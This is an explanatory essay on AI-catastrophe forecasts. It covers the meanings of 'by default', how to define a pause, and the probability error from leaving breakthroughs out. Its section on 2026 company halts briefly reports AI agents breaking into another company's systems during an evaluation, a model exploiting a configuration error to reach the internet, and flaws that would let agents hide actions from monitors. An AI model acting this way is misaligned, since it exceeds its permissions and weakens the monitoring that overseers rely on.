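# AI risk forecasts without a pause: what the default scenario assumes and which breakthroughs it leaves out

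## What does a risk forecast without a pause assume?

Researchers, forecasters and campaigners have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI. Many of their estimates are for what will happen "by default", which roughly means that companies keep building more capable systems, nobody halts them, and no improbable invention changes the situation. One such invention would be sudden success at whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer.

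Assumptions like these make up a baseline, the conditions under which a forecaster makes an estimate and against which she can compare other courses of action. A no-pause baseline assumes only that AI development does not pause and that certain named, unlikely breakthroughs do not happen. For everything else, the forecaster uses her own expectations.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will pause frontier AI, that is, deliberately halt or strongly slow work on the most capable systems. She puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% without a pause and 10% with one. If someone asks her how likely a catastrophe is, she could answer 40%, assuming no pause, or 25%, averaging over both possibilities, without changing her mind about anything.

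Both answers are honest. The 40% is a conditional forecast, a probability given that some stated condition holds, and the 25% is an all-things-considered forecast. A standard rule of probability connects them:

P(C) = P(C | pause) P(pause) + P(C | no pause) P(no pause)

C is a catastrophe within the period the forecast covers, and P(C) is its overall probability. P(C | pause) is the probability of catastrophe if a pause happens, and P(pause) is the probability that one does. P(C | no pause) and P(no pause) are the corresponding probabilities for continued development. For the researcher above, P(C) is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.25.

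The arithmetic requires every possible outcome to count as either "pause" or "no pause", but not both, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. Forecasters therefore need a boundary between a pause and a slowdown, and people who argue about pauses do not agree on one. In 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, a blog account of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, they could not agree on what "pause" meant.

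A no-pause baseline is also slightly narrower than the formula's "no pause" term, because it leaves out futures with strange breakthroughs. As long as those breakthroughs are very unlikely, the two numbers barely differ, and a forecaster can use one for the other.

The gap between the researcher's two answers depends a good deal on P(pause). Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, called for a global stop to frontier AI development. A commenter posting as evhub replied with a P(doom), forum shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, of around 80%, but called global stops and pauses "basically unworkable". For someone who believes that, P(pause) is close to 0, so the two forecasts nearly coincide and it hardly matters which one evhub meant. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argued against an indefinite pause partly because he considered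 one a serious possibility. Forecasters who agree that it is a serious possibility need to say which forecast they are giving.

Forecasts can also depend on other conditions. Colbourn's own estimate was about 90% for p(doom|AGI), the probability of doom given artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board. P(C | no pause) would usually be lower, because AGI might not arrive within the forecast period even without a pause. Colbourn had little reason to separate the two because he thought AGI was zero to five years away, but a forecaster who expects a long wait does have reason to.

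### Three meanings of "default"

The phrase "by default" and the baseline it refers to have no standard definition, and few people who use the phrase give a formula. "Default" can mean the most likely path, the path on which nobody mounts a targeted response, or the path on which current policy does not change.

Colbourn uses "default" to mean "most likely" when he writes in his essay that "the most likely (default) outcome of AGI is doom". The word adds no assumption of its own here, because it only repeats that doom is the outcome he expects once AGI exists.

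The assumption that no one responds to the risk came up in a later exchange. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a survey of the upheavals that very fast AI progress could bring, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) granted that there are reasonable arguments for expecting misalignment (AI systems with goals their developers did not intend), and then a takeover, as the "default" outcome "without concerted efforts to prevent it". Colbourn cited this sentence in a comment on the paper's forum announcement and argued that takeover, as the default outcome, outweighed everything else the paper discussed. He could not see where estimates of around 10% came from, such as those in a survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, and he asked what was happening in the other 90%.

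Fin Moorhouse, who posts as finm, replied to him on 23 March 2025 that he took "default" to mean something more like "conditioning on no specific response and/or targeted countermeasures", and not necessarily "unconditionally likely". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the paper Forethought published, is consistent with this reading. It says that many of the challenges it lists will not go well by default "unless we prepare in advance".

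Moorhouse's definition resolves Colbourn's puzzle. Takeover can be very likely if nobody responds and still have a 10% probability overall, as long as somebody will probably respond and the response will probably work. The disagreement is about whether those two conditions hold. Colbourn thinks the only viable way to avoid a takeover is to stop building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If he is right, all other countermeasures together barely reduce the probability of takeover, and the default in Moorhouse's sense is also the most likely outcome while development continues.

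Moorhouse limited his definition by requiring that an outcome be plausible unconditionally before anyone calls it the default, and he tentatively suggested a threshold of about 5%. For example, everyone on a road trip would die if nobody steered out of oncoming traffic, but he thought it would be misleading to call that the trip's default outcome. The 5% is an offhand figure from a forum comment and shouldn't be relied on much, but it seems right that a conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead if its condition almost never holds.

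The same thread has a similar dispute about the verb "assume". Colbourn objected that the paper took an intelligence explosion, a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of AI systems, to be inevitable. One of the paper's authors replied that MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed it in the sense of "is conditional on", not asserted it outright. They had also said separately that they thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century. Readers can therefore combine the conditional claim with the likelihood of its condition, which most uses of "by default" don't allow.

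Colbourn again gives the clearest wording of the remaining meaning, in which present policy is held fixed. In a comment under *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he explained that by "default" he meant that AGI development continues "at the rate we currently are, without an indefinite global pause". He added that this was so regardless of how many resources went into safety, because without a pause there would not be enough time to solve the problem. If governments launched a safety programme ten times the size of anything now under way and let the companies carry on as before, the world would still be on the default path by Colbourn's definition but not by Moorhouse's, because such a programme is a targeted countermeasure.

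Anthony Aguirre's chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* likewise starts from the present course, which he describes as a race among a handful of massive private companies. Development can speed up under present policy if AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, and in that case a forecaster who holds policy fixed has to let the pace rise. A no-pause baseline assumes less than a fixed pace or a fixed policy, because it allows both to change as long as the result does not amount to a pause.

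The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence, attaches several different conditions to the word "default". MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not intervene to halt development. It then says that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Someone who expected governments to act could accept this conditional forecast and still put the overall chance of extinction much lower. The two conditions also differ slightly, because governments could respond aggressively by building what MIRI calls an off switch, the monitoring and chain of command needed to shut projects down, without yet halting anything.

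Elsewhere, the same essay gives extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This condition holds knowledge fixed instead of policy. MIRI's view that knowledge will not improve fast enough connects the two conditions. MIRI argues that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to identify solutions that work. The conditions are roughly interchangeable for a reader who accepts this view, but otherwise they lead to different risk estimates. In MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, the condition is that superintelligence exists. On its page about itself, MIRI writes that "the default outcome is human extinction" without stating a condition, adding only that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies succeed.

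### What stays in the baseline

A forecast that rules out only a pause and a few unlikely breakthroughs still includes many other developments, such as ordinary safety research. The forecaster has to judge how much of that research there will be, and extrapolating linearly from today's effort is risky. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and, according to MIRI, disbanded it ten months later after mass resignations. Barnett, by contrast, expected alignment work and monitoring to increase greatly as systems become more capable.

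The baseline should also include research that AI systems carry out or speed up, which may matter more than anything else in it. If systems about as good as human researchers exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones do, developers can use them for safety work, and the dangerous step takes place in a world quite unlike the present one. If the interval is only a few weeks, developers can do little with it. MIRI considers plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound. A commenter in the *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* thread was more optimistic, saying that the possibility of automating alignment, together with a suspicion that people overrate scientific difficulty, was enough to cut P(doom) by a lot, arguably tenfold. A forecaster who thinks such help is unlikely still has to explain leaving it out, because low probability alone doesn't determine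 which breakthroughs a baseline can omit.

A no-pause forecast can also include warning incidents, even a serious accident that leads to closer monitoring and stricter testing, but not one after which governments stop development. MIRI gives bots spreading misinformation during a public health emergency as an example of a warning incident, and observes that even clear evidence of danger does not necessarily produce the political will for an international halt. Colbourn, with Covid and Chernobyl in mind, thought it likely that people would have to die before governments regulated enough, and warned that the first disaster might be too large to learn from.

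Many proposals would regulate AI without pausing it. Barnett favoured compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill discussed mandatory tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before release, and noted that such rules could also slow the fastest period of development. The commenter evhub wanted governments to enforce responsible scaling policies, under which a company whose model showed a dangerous capability in testing would have to stop scaling while compliant rivals continued. Whether a forecast without a pause can include a stop at one company depends on how the forecaster defines a pause.

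A forecast without a pause can still assume that people act to make AI safe. In the comments under Barnett's post, David Manheim regarded doom as the default, though not inevitable, because AI would not be safe "without concerted effort to make AI safe". Barnett agreed that a world without such effort would be disastrous, but he did not call that world the default. By "default" he meant a world without major intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. He expected everyone else to still act, with every relevant country regulating AI, monitoring how people train and use it, and holding bad actors liable for harm. He found a good outcome plausible under those conditions.

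The two men disagreed about other things, including how well AI motives would generalise beyond training, but they agreed about the no-effort world, though only one of them called it the default. An estimate for that world will normally be higher than one for a no-pause baseline, which includes safety work and regulation, unless those efforts are useless or harmful. Quoting the no-effort estimate as the risk "without a pause" therefore overstates the risk the forecaster expects if governments merely decline to stop AI development.

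## What counts as a pause?

Companies and governments can hold back AI development in many ways, so a forecaster who assumes "no pause" has to decide which of them to rule out. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each halted some of their training after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies continued other training and kept selling their products. Anyone who had published a no-pause forecast that January would have struggled to say whether the assumption still held.

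Restraints differ in whom they bind. A company can stop its own work, a government can stop every company in its territory, and a treaty could stop developers everywhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires governments and industry to coordinate in a way that others can verify.

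Restraints also differ in what they stop. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of data. They then train it with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for succeeding at tasks, and later deploy it to customers. A restraint can halt any of these stages, cap the computing power a developer may use, or forbid research into new algorithms and chips. Halting deployment alone may slow progress very little, because the developer can still use the unreleased model to help build the next one.

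A restraint can begin on a set date or be triggered by an event, such as a failed test or an accident. It can end on a set date or only when developers meet some standard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favours a standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, however long that takes. Restraints also differ in whether outsiders can check that the work has stopped.

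### Unconditional, conditional and indefinite pauses

Many of these distinctions came up in the 2023 debate that Ben West hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some participants wanted an unconditional pause, a ban that applies whatever safety tests show. A typical proposal would have banned systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by limiting the computing power that developers could use for training. Since better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. In one scenario from the debate, the resources needed to build a catastrophic system fell by a factor of about three each year.

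Under a conditional pause, developers have to stop only when a system crosses a danger threshold in standard tests. For example, regulators could test whether a model can copy itself to new computers and keep itself running, and order a stop if it completes 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability. The developer could continue after giving enough evidence that the danger will not arise.

Supporters of the conditional version pointed out that safety researchers would have stronger models to study by the time the pause began. They also expected it to win more support, because no company would have to give up anything it is already doing. But a blanket ban is easier to explain and harder to game, and it carries less risk that tests will miss when a system becomes dangerous.

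A law that requires a pause only when an AI system crosses a threshold can be in force for years without stopping anyone. During that time, the law is part of the no-pause baseline. A forecaster who expects such a law but assumes no pause is also assuming that no system crosses the threshold, or that every developer whose system does can quickly satisfy the regulator.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as one in which legal restrictions delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. Applying this definition means estimating how fast AI would have spread without the restrictions.

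Governments could bring about such a pause by passing an explicit ban or by extending a temporary one. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months, but it became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power altogether. Regulators could also make rules strict enough to work as a ban. Barnett compared this with nuclear energy in the United States, where building a plant is nominally legal but capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. By contrast, the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 soon ended. Forecasters often can't tell whether a new moratorium will last.

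### The company halts of 2026

Anthropic once had a conditional pause, a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic rolled this commitment back in February 2026, when it introduced version 3.0 of the policy. The new version includes a public list of safety goals and a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but Anthropic makes clear that the goals are not hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy, but it was still the clearest advance statement of when the company would pause training.

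OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. The company halted some of its training in summer 2026. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

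OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI's policy team stressed that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", which seems fair.

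Some of the slowdown continued after the halt. OpenAI now monitors its strongest models during RL training and during evaluations that involve tools, which it said takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This slows research somewhat but doesn't stop any of it, so a definition that counts only halts will exclude it.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had similarly paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks on unreleased models. By then most of its RL training had resumed, although some environments still needed manual review. In April, well before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its main RL environments for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of them. The April freeze is better described as quality control than as a pause, but a definition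 that covers every deliberate interruption would probably include it.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a blog post on the summer's events, concluded that neither company was "fully pausing" and that the campaign group PauseAI would want a far broader and longer pause. It still called the halts substantial, because both companies had stopped the work they couldn't trust until precautions were in place.

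OpenAI's next halt was shorter but covered more of its work. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that both resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

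OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported several weaknesses that a review earlier in the year found in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes.

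In late September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to a list of the year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The decision held back a product but did not necessarily slow the development of later models.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to stop training, so by almost any definition it isn't a pause. If an auditor's findings persuaded a company to stop training, that stop would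 count as the pause, and the accord would be only part of the reason for it.

### Pacing without pausing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for slowing AI down while rejecting a pause. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and set out principles for legislation. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

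Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their own successors. It doesn't apply to work on alignment, safety or security.

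In the same essay, Amodei called "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable". Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wanted to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In the terms of the 2023 debate, that is a conditional pause. Amodei and a supporter of conditional pauses could therefore want much the same law, but Amodei would include it in a no-pause baseline.

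The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called Anthropic's delay a pause in its title, though Amodei didn't use that word and said that Anthropic "delayed" the work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts and scenarios, used "pause" to mean something much larger. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

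Outsiders can check very little about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin training. The company's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches took this as evidence that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the prospectus is also Anthropic's own account. Better evidence may become available because Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

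Releases are a poor guide to whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the autumn, including two on 9 November. But a company may finish training a model long before customers see it, so a halt in training can take months to affect releases.

### Cases near the boundary

Suppose one leading company stops all training. If it is g months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for d months, the frontier, meaning the most capable system available, is delayed by d or g months, whichever is shorter, as long as the rival keeps its pace. After g months the rival catches up and moves the frontier forward itself. If the company was not in the lead, its stop doesn't delay the frontier.

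Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a two-year stop would delay the frontier by only a few months if the leader stopped alone, and by perhaps a year if every American company stopped. The delay could be longer if rivals slow down once the leader stops, or shorter if they hire its researchers. Either way, a total stop at one company may change a forecast less than a mild rule that binds every company.

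Regulation is harder to classify because the same law could pause AI or not, depending on how strict its limits are. In a safety-case regime, outside assessors estimate the risk from each developer's work and the government caps it. Companies can keep building more capable systems as long as their estimated risk stays under the cap, so the regime may never cause a pause. It could also stop all of them for decades if the cap is low and safety research is slow. If companies faced a strict demand to "prove" their systems safe, Barnett did not expect them to manage it within six months without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and he doubted they could do it even in decades.

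A chip shortage can slow AI development as much as a law can, even if nobody intends it. If a pause has to be deliberate, a shortage caused by an earthquake or a lack of factories belongs in the baseline, and the forecaster should allow for it when estimating how fast AI will progress. A shortage that governments create to slow AI does not belong there. Barnett considered an international ban that raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1000%, and thought that ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. On his figures, hardware would become 11 times as expensive, but prices halve every two to three years, so they would fall by a factor of 11 in about seven to ten years. Whether that is a long pause or a temporary slowdown depends on how soon the forecaster expects dangerous systems.

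War raises the same question of intent. A conflict that happens to destroy chip factories causes another shortage. An attack on data centres meant to stop a rival's AI programme is deliberate, but the rival's developers haven't agreed to stop and may restart as soon as they can. Lifland's fallback, if China refuses a deal and races ahead, includes "various strategies to slow down China". A forecaster who defines a pause as something governments adopt for safety would keep sabotage in the baseline, while one who counts any deliberate slowdown as a pause would exclude it.

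### A narrow and a broad definition

Under one of the narrowest definitions, a pause happens only if governments stop every leading developer from training more capable systems for at least six months. Under one of the broadest, a pause is any deliberate act that holds back training or research at even one leading developer, even for just a couple of weeks.

The researcher in the opening example put the risk of catastrophe at 40% without a pause and 10% with one, and thought a pause had a 50% chance. Suppose she was using the narrow definition, and half of her no-pause futures, a quarter of the total, include partial restraint such as company halts and strict licensing. Suppose also that she puts the risk at 30% in those futures and 50% in the other half, where nobody holds AI back. The average is her 40%.

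If she switches to the broad definition, the futures with partial restraint count as pauses. Her no-pause estimate rises to 50%. Her estimate given a pause rises as well, from 10% to about 17%:

(0.50 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30) / 0.75 ≈ 0.17

Both conditional forecasts have gone up, yet her all-things-considered forecast is still 25% and she thinks the same about every individual future.

The broad definition is now awkward to use because its no-pause condition has been false since the summer of 2026 at the latest. A forecaster could count only future pauses, but another two-week halt at one company would make the condition false again. The narrow definition avoids this problem, but readers may take "no pause" to mean that development moves as fast as competition and technology allow, with no rule that slows it, when the estimate assumes a good deal of restraint.

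Barnett defines a pause by the delay it causes, which comes closer to what matters for risk, and a forecaster could choose a much shorter delay than his ten years. But to use this definition, people would have to agree on how fast AI would have developed without the pause, which they could dispute long after the event. A forecaster would probably do better to choose a rule that others can check and to state which kinds of restraint the forecast still includes.

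| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt of RL training, August 2026 | In the baseline | Pause |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run, until 28 August | In the baseline | Pause |
| Anthropic's halt of higher-risk RL environments, summer 2026 | In the baseline | Pause |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt, September 2026 | In the baseline | Pause |
| OpenAI's halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | In the baseline | In the baseline, unless it also slows research |
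| White House accord | In the baseline | In the baseline |
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | In the baseline | Pause |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research | In the baseline | Pause |
| One leading company stops for good | In the baseline | Pause |
| Conditional-pause law whose threshold no system has crossed | In the baseline | In the baseline |
| Safety-case regime | Pause only if the cap stops every leading developer for six months | Pause if the cap holds back any leading developer |
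| Accidental chip shortage | In the baseline | In the baseline |
| War that happens to damage chip supply | In the baseline | In the baseline |
| Sabotage meant to stop a rival's AI programme | In the baseline | Pause |
| Year-long international ban on training more capable systems | Pause | Pause |

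## Which unlikely breakthroughs are left out, and by what rule?

A forecaster who uses a no-pause baseline also assumes that a few breakthroughs won't happen, usually ones that are improbable, hard to model and decisive if they occur. Suppose a minister wants to know how dangerous AI will become if companies carry on as they are. The minister mostly needs to hear about the ordinary case. If the forecaster included a 2% chance that some invention transforms the situation, she would have to work out what the world would look like afterwards, and her readers might spend more time arguing about the invention than about the companies.

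Some possibilities are so unlikely that nobody expects a forecaster to model them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. A commenter on the scenario argued that any delay gives humanity time for a miracle and, lacking a better guess, suggested that space aliens might arrive and help.

Other possibilities are more serious but almost as hard to put numbers on. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which compares ways of making people much better at solving difficult problems, calls its summary a "table of made-up numbers". Adding those numbers to an estimate of AI risk would make the estimate look more complete but no more accurate.

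Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left most future technology out of the takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement explains, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that nobody can predict which breakthroughs will come in what order, any more than the exact weather a month from now, and that more futuristic details would distract readers. These are good reasons to leave breakthroughs out of a story, which has to follow one path. But a forecaster can include a breakthrough without claiming that it will happen, because a probability can average over many paths. Whether a breakthrough is worth including depends on how far off the estimate would be without it.

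### The cost of one exclusion

Let B be a breakthrough and b the probability that it happens within the forecast period. All the probabilities here assume that there is no pause. The rule that connected the pause and no-pause forecasts also works for B:

P(C) = b P(C | B) + (1 − b) P(C | not B)

Subtracting P(C | not B) from both sides gives the error from leaving B out:

P(C) − P(C | not B) = b [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

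The term in brackets is the difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Leaving B out therefore changes the estimate by at most b.

Suppose breakthrough B has a 2% chance of happening and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 20%. The full estimate is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.592, or 59.2%, so a forecaster who ignores B and reports 60% is off by less than a percentage point. The full estimate would be 58.8% if B removed the risk entirely and 60.8% if B made catastrophe certain.

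The bound is less reassuring when the estimate is low. If a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and leaves out a 3% chance of a breakthrough that would raise it to 80%, her full estimate should be about 7%. That is only about two percentage points higher, but it is nearly one and a half times the risk she reported.

The error also depends on how much B would change the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares list several other ways their story could have begun. Researchers might find a way for AI to keep learning throughout its life, or language models might stall for years until someone discovers a better algorithm. There might also be no breakthrough, only gradual progress until AI systems can push humans aside. They expect nearly all such paths to end in disaster. On that view, P(C | B) and P(C | not B) are almost equal, so leaving B out adds almost no error even if B is likely.

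Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks the path matters more. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) he compares the book's story with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which each generation of AI systems helps build the next. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic, partly because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. He expects warning signs if the world is on such a path. Someone who counts on those signs should care a lot about the probability of a jump that would come without them.

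### Many small exclusions

A forecaster who leaves out one 3% event after another can end up a long way from her full estimate. Suppose she excludes ten independent breakthroughs, each with a 3% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.74, so there is a 26% chance of at least one. If any of them would cut the risk from 60% to 20%, and a second would make no further difference, the full estimate is:

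0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.20 ≈ 0.50

She has overstated the risk by about ten points, although no single exclusion would have moved the estimate by much more than one.

Breakthroughs may not be independent. If faster science makes all ten more likely, they will tend to arrive together, and the chance of getting at least one is lower than 26%. That chance would be 3% if they always arrived together and 30% if no two could happen together. A forecaster who can't judge how they are related can still add up the individual probabilities, because the total error from leaving the breakthroughs out can never exceed that sum.

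Leaving out breakthroughs of only one kind creates a bias. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a rescue, meaning some breakthrough that cuts the risk to 20%, and a 10% chance of a new danger that raises it to 90%. In the remaining 80% of futures neither happens and the risk is 60%. If the forecaster rules out rescues but keeps the new dangers, she has to divide by the 90% of futures that remain:

(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) / 0.90 ≈ 0.63

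The other choices work the same way:

| What the forecaster leaves out | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% |
| Both rescues and new dangers | 60% |
| Rescues only | 63% |
| New dangers only | 56% |

Leaving out both unlikely rescues and unlikely new dangers hardly matters here because their effects nearly cancel. But two forecasters who agreed on how likely every future is could honestly report different risks if each left out only one kind. One who dismissed rescues as miracles would report 63%, and one who dismissed new dangers as science fiction would report 56%. People who study how AI could go wrong will probably find new dangers easier to imagine than rescues, and they may count the dangers as ordinary progress.

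### A new AI paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects somebody to discover a different and far more efficient learning algorithm, a breakthrough that many forecasters leave out. He argued in 2025 that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies improve them. His main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million similar repeating units. People have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, though evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets.

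Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip would be enough to train such an AI to human level. He thinks getting from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the comparable figure in the millions. He expects this step to take two years at most and thinks a single training run might be enough, so superintelligence could arrive in a world much like today's.

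According to Byrnes, more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He says many of them readily agree that AI algorithms might change in important ways, but then answer every other question as if they won't. If he is right, many forecasters leave out a new paradigm without saying so, even though some of them don't consider one improbable.

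Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, argued for a slower transition in a long reply. He expects researchers to build weaker versions of any new paradigm first and combine them with language models, so the existing trend might steepen without a sudden jump. He also thinks the first useful versions would need huge clusters of chips. In his view, someone would have used a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

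Greenblatt thought a simple algorithm could still be slow to find or imperfect. He pointed out that the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to the present systems took years of research. An early brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and closing that gap would also take time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes revised in February 2026, cites estimates that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly three to four each year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take about five to seven years. Byrnes doubts that brain-like AI would improve at the same rate, because he thinks much of the progress comes from language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power, which brain-like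 AI would not share.

Byrnes compared his new paradigm to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argued that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. But Greenblatt estimated that going far beyond that level took 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching it. He added that people had already built strong Go programs by other methods, which suggests that language models would automate a good deal of human work before a new paradigm overtook them.

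Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where people could have made a fortune from them years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. This record suggests that the sudden breakthrough he describes is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a new paradigm that arrives gradually.

A forecaster should distinguish between those two possibilities. If Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm changes the speed of ordinary progress, and a no-pause baseline can include it. The discovery of an algorithm that needs little compute and leads to superintelligence within months is a better candidate for exclusion. But Byrnes considers something close to this most likely, so a forecast that excludes it is of little use to him.

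A forecaster with an intermediate view may not be able to exclude it either. Another commenter noted that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs only around $200,000. He thought cheap computing alone did not justify putting the chance of AGI within ten years much above 25%. If a forecaster gave Byrnes's version a 25% chance and thought it would raise the risk from 60% to 90%, leaving it out would lower her estimate from 67.5% to 60%.

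The same breakthrough could undermine a pause. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that limits on giant data centres would do little if someone published an algorithm that ran on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and a third pointed out that the plan also tries to slow research on algorithms. A forecaster who excludes the breakthrough from her no-pause estimate therefore has to decide whether to also exclude it from her estimate with a pause.

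### Smarter humans

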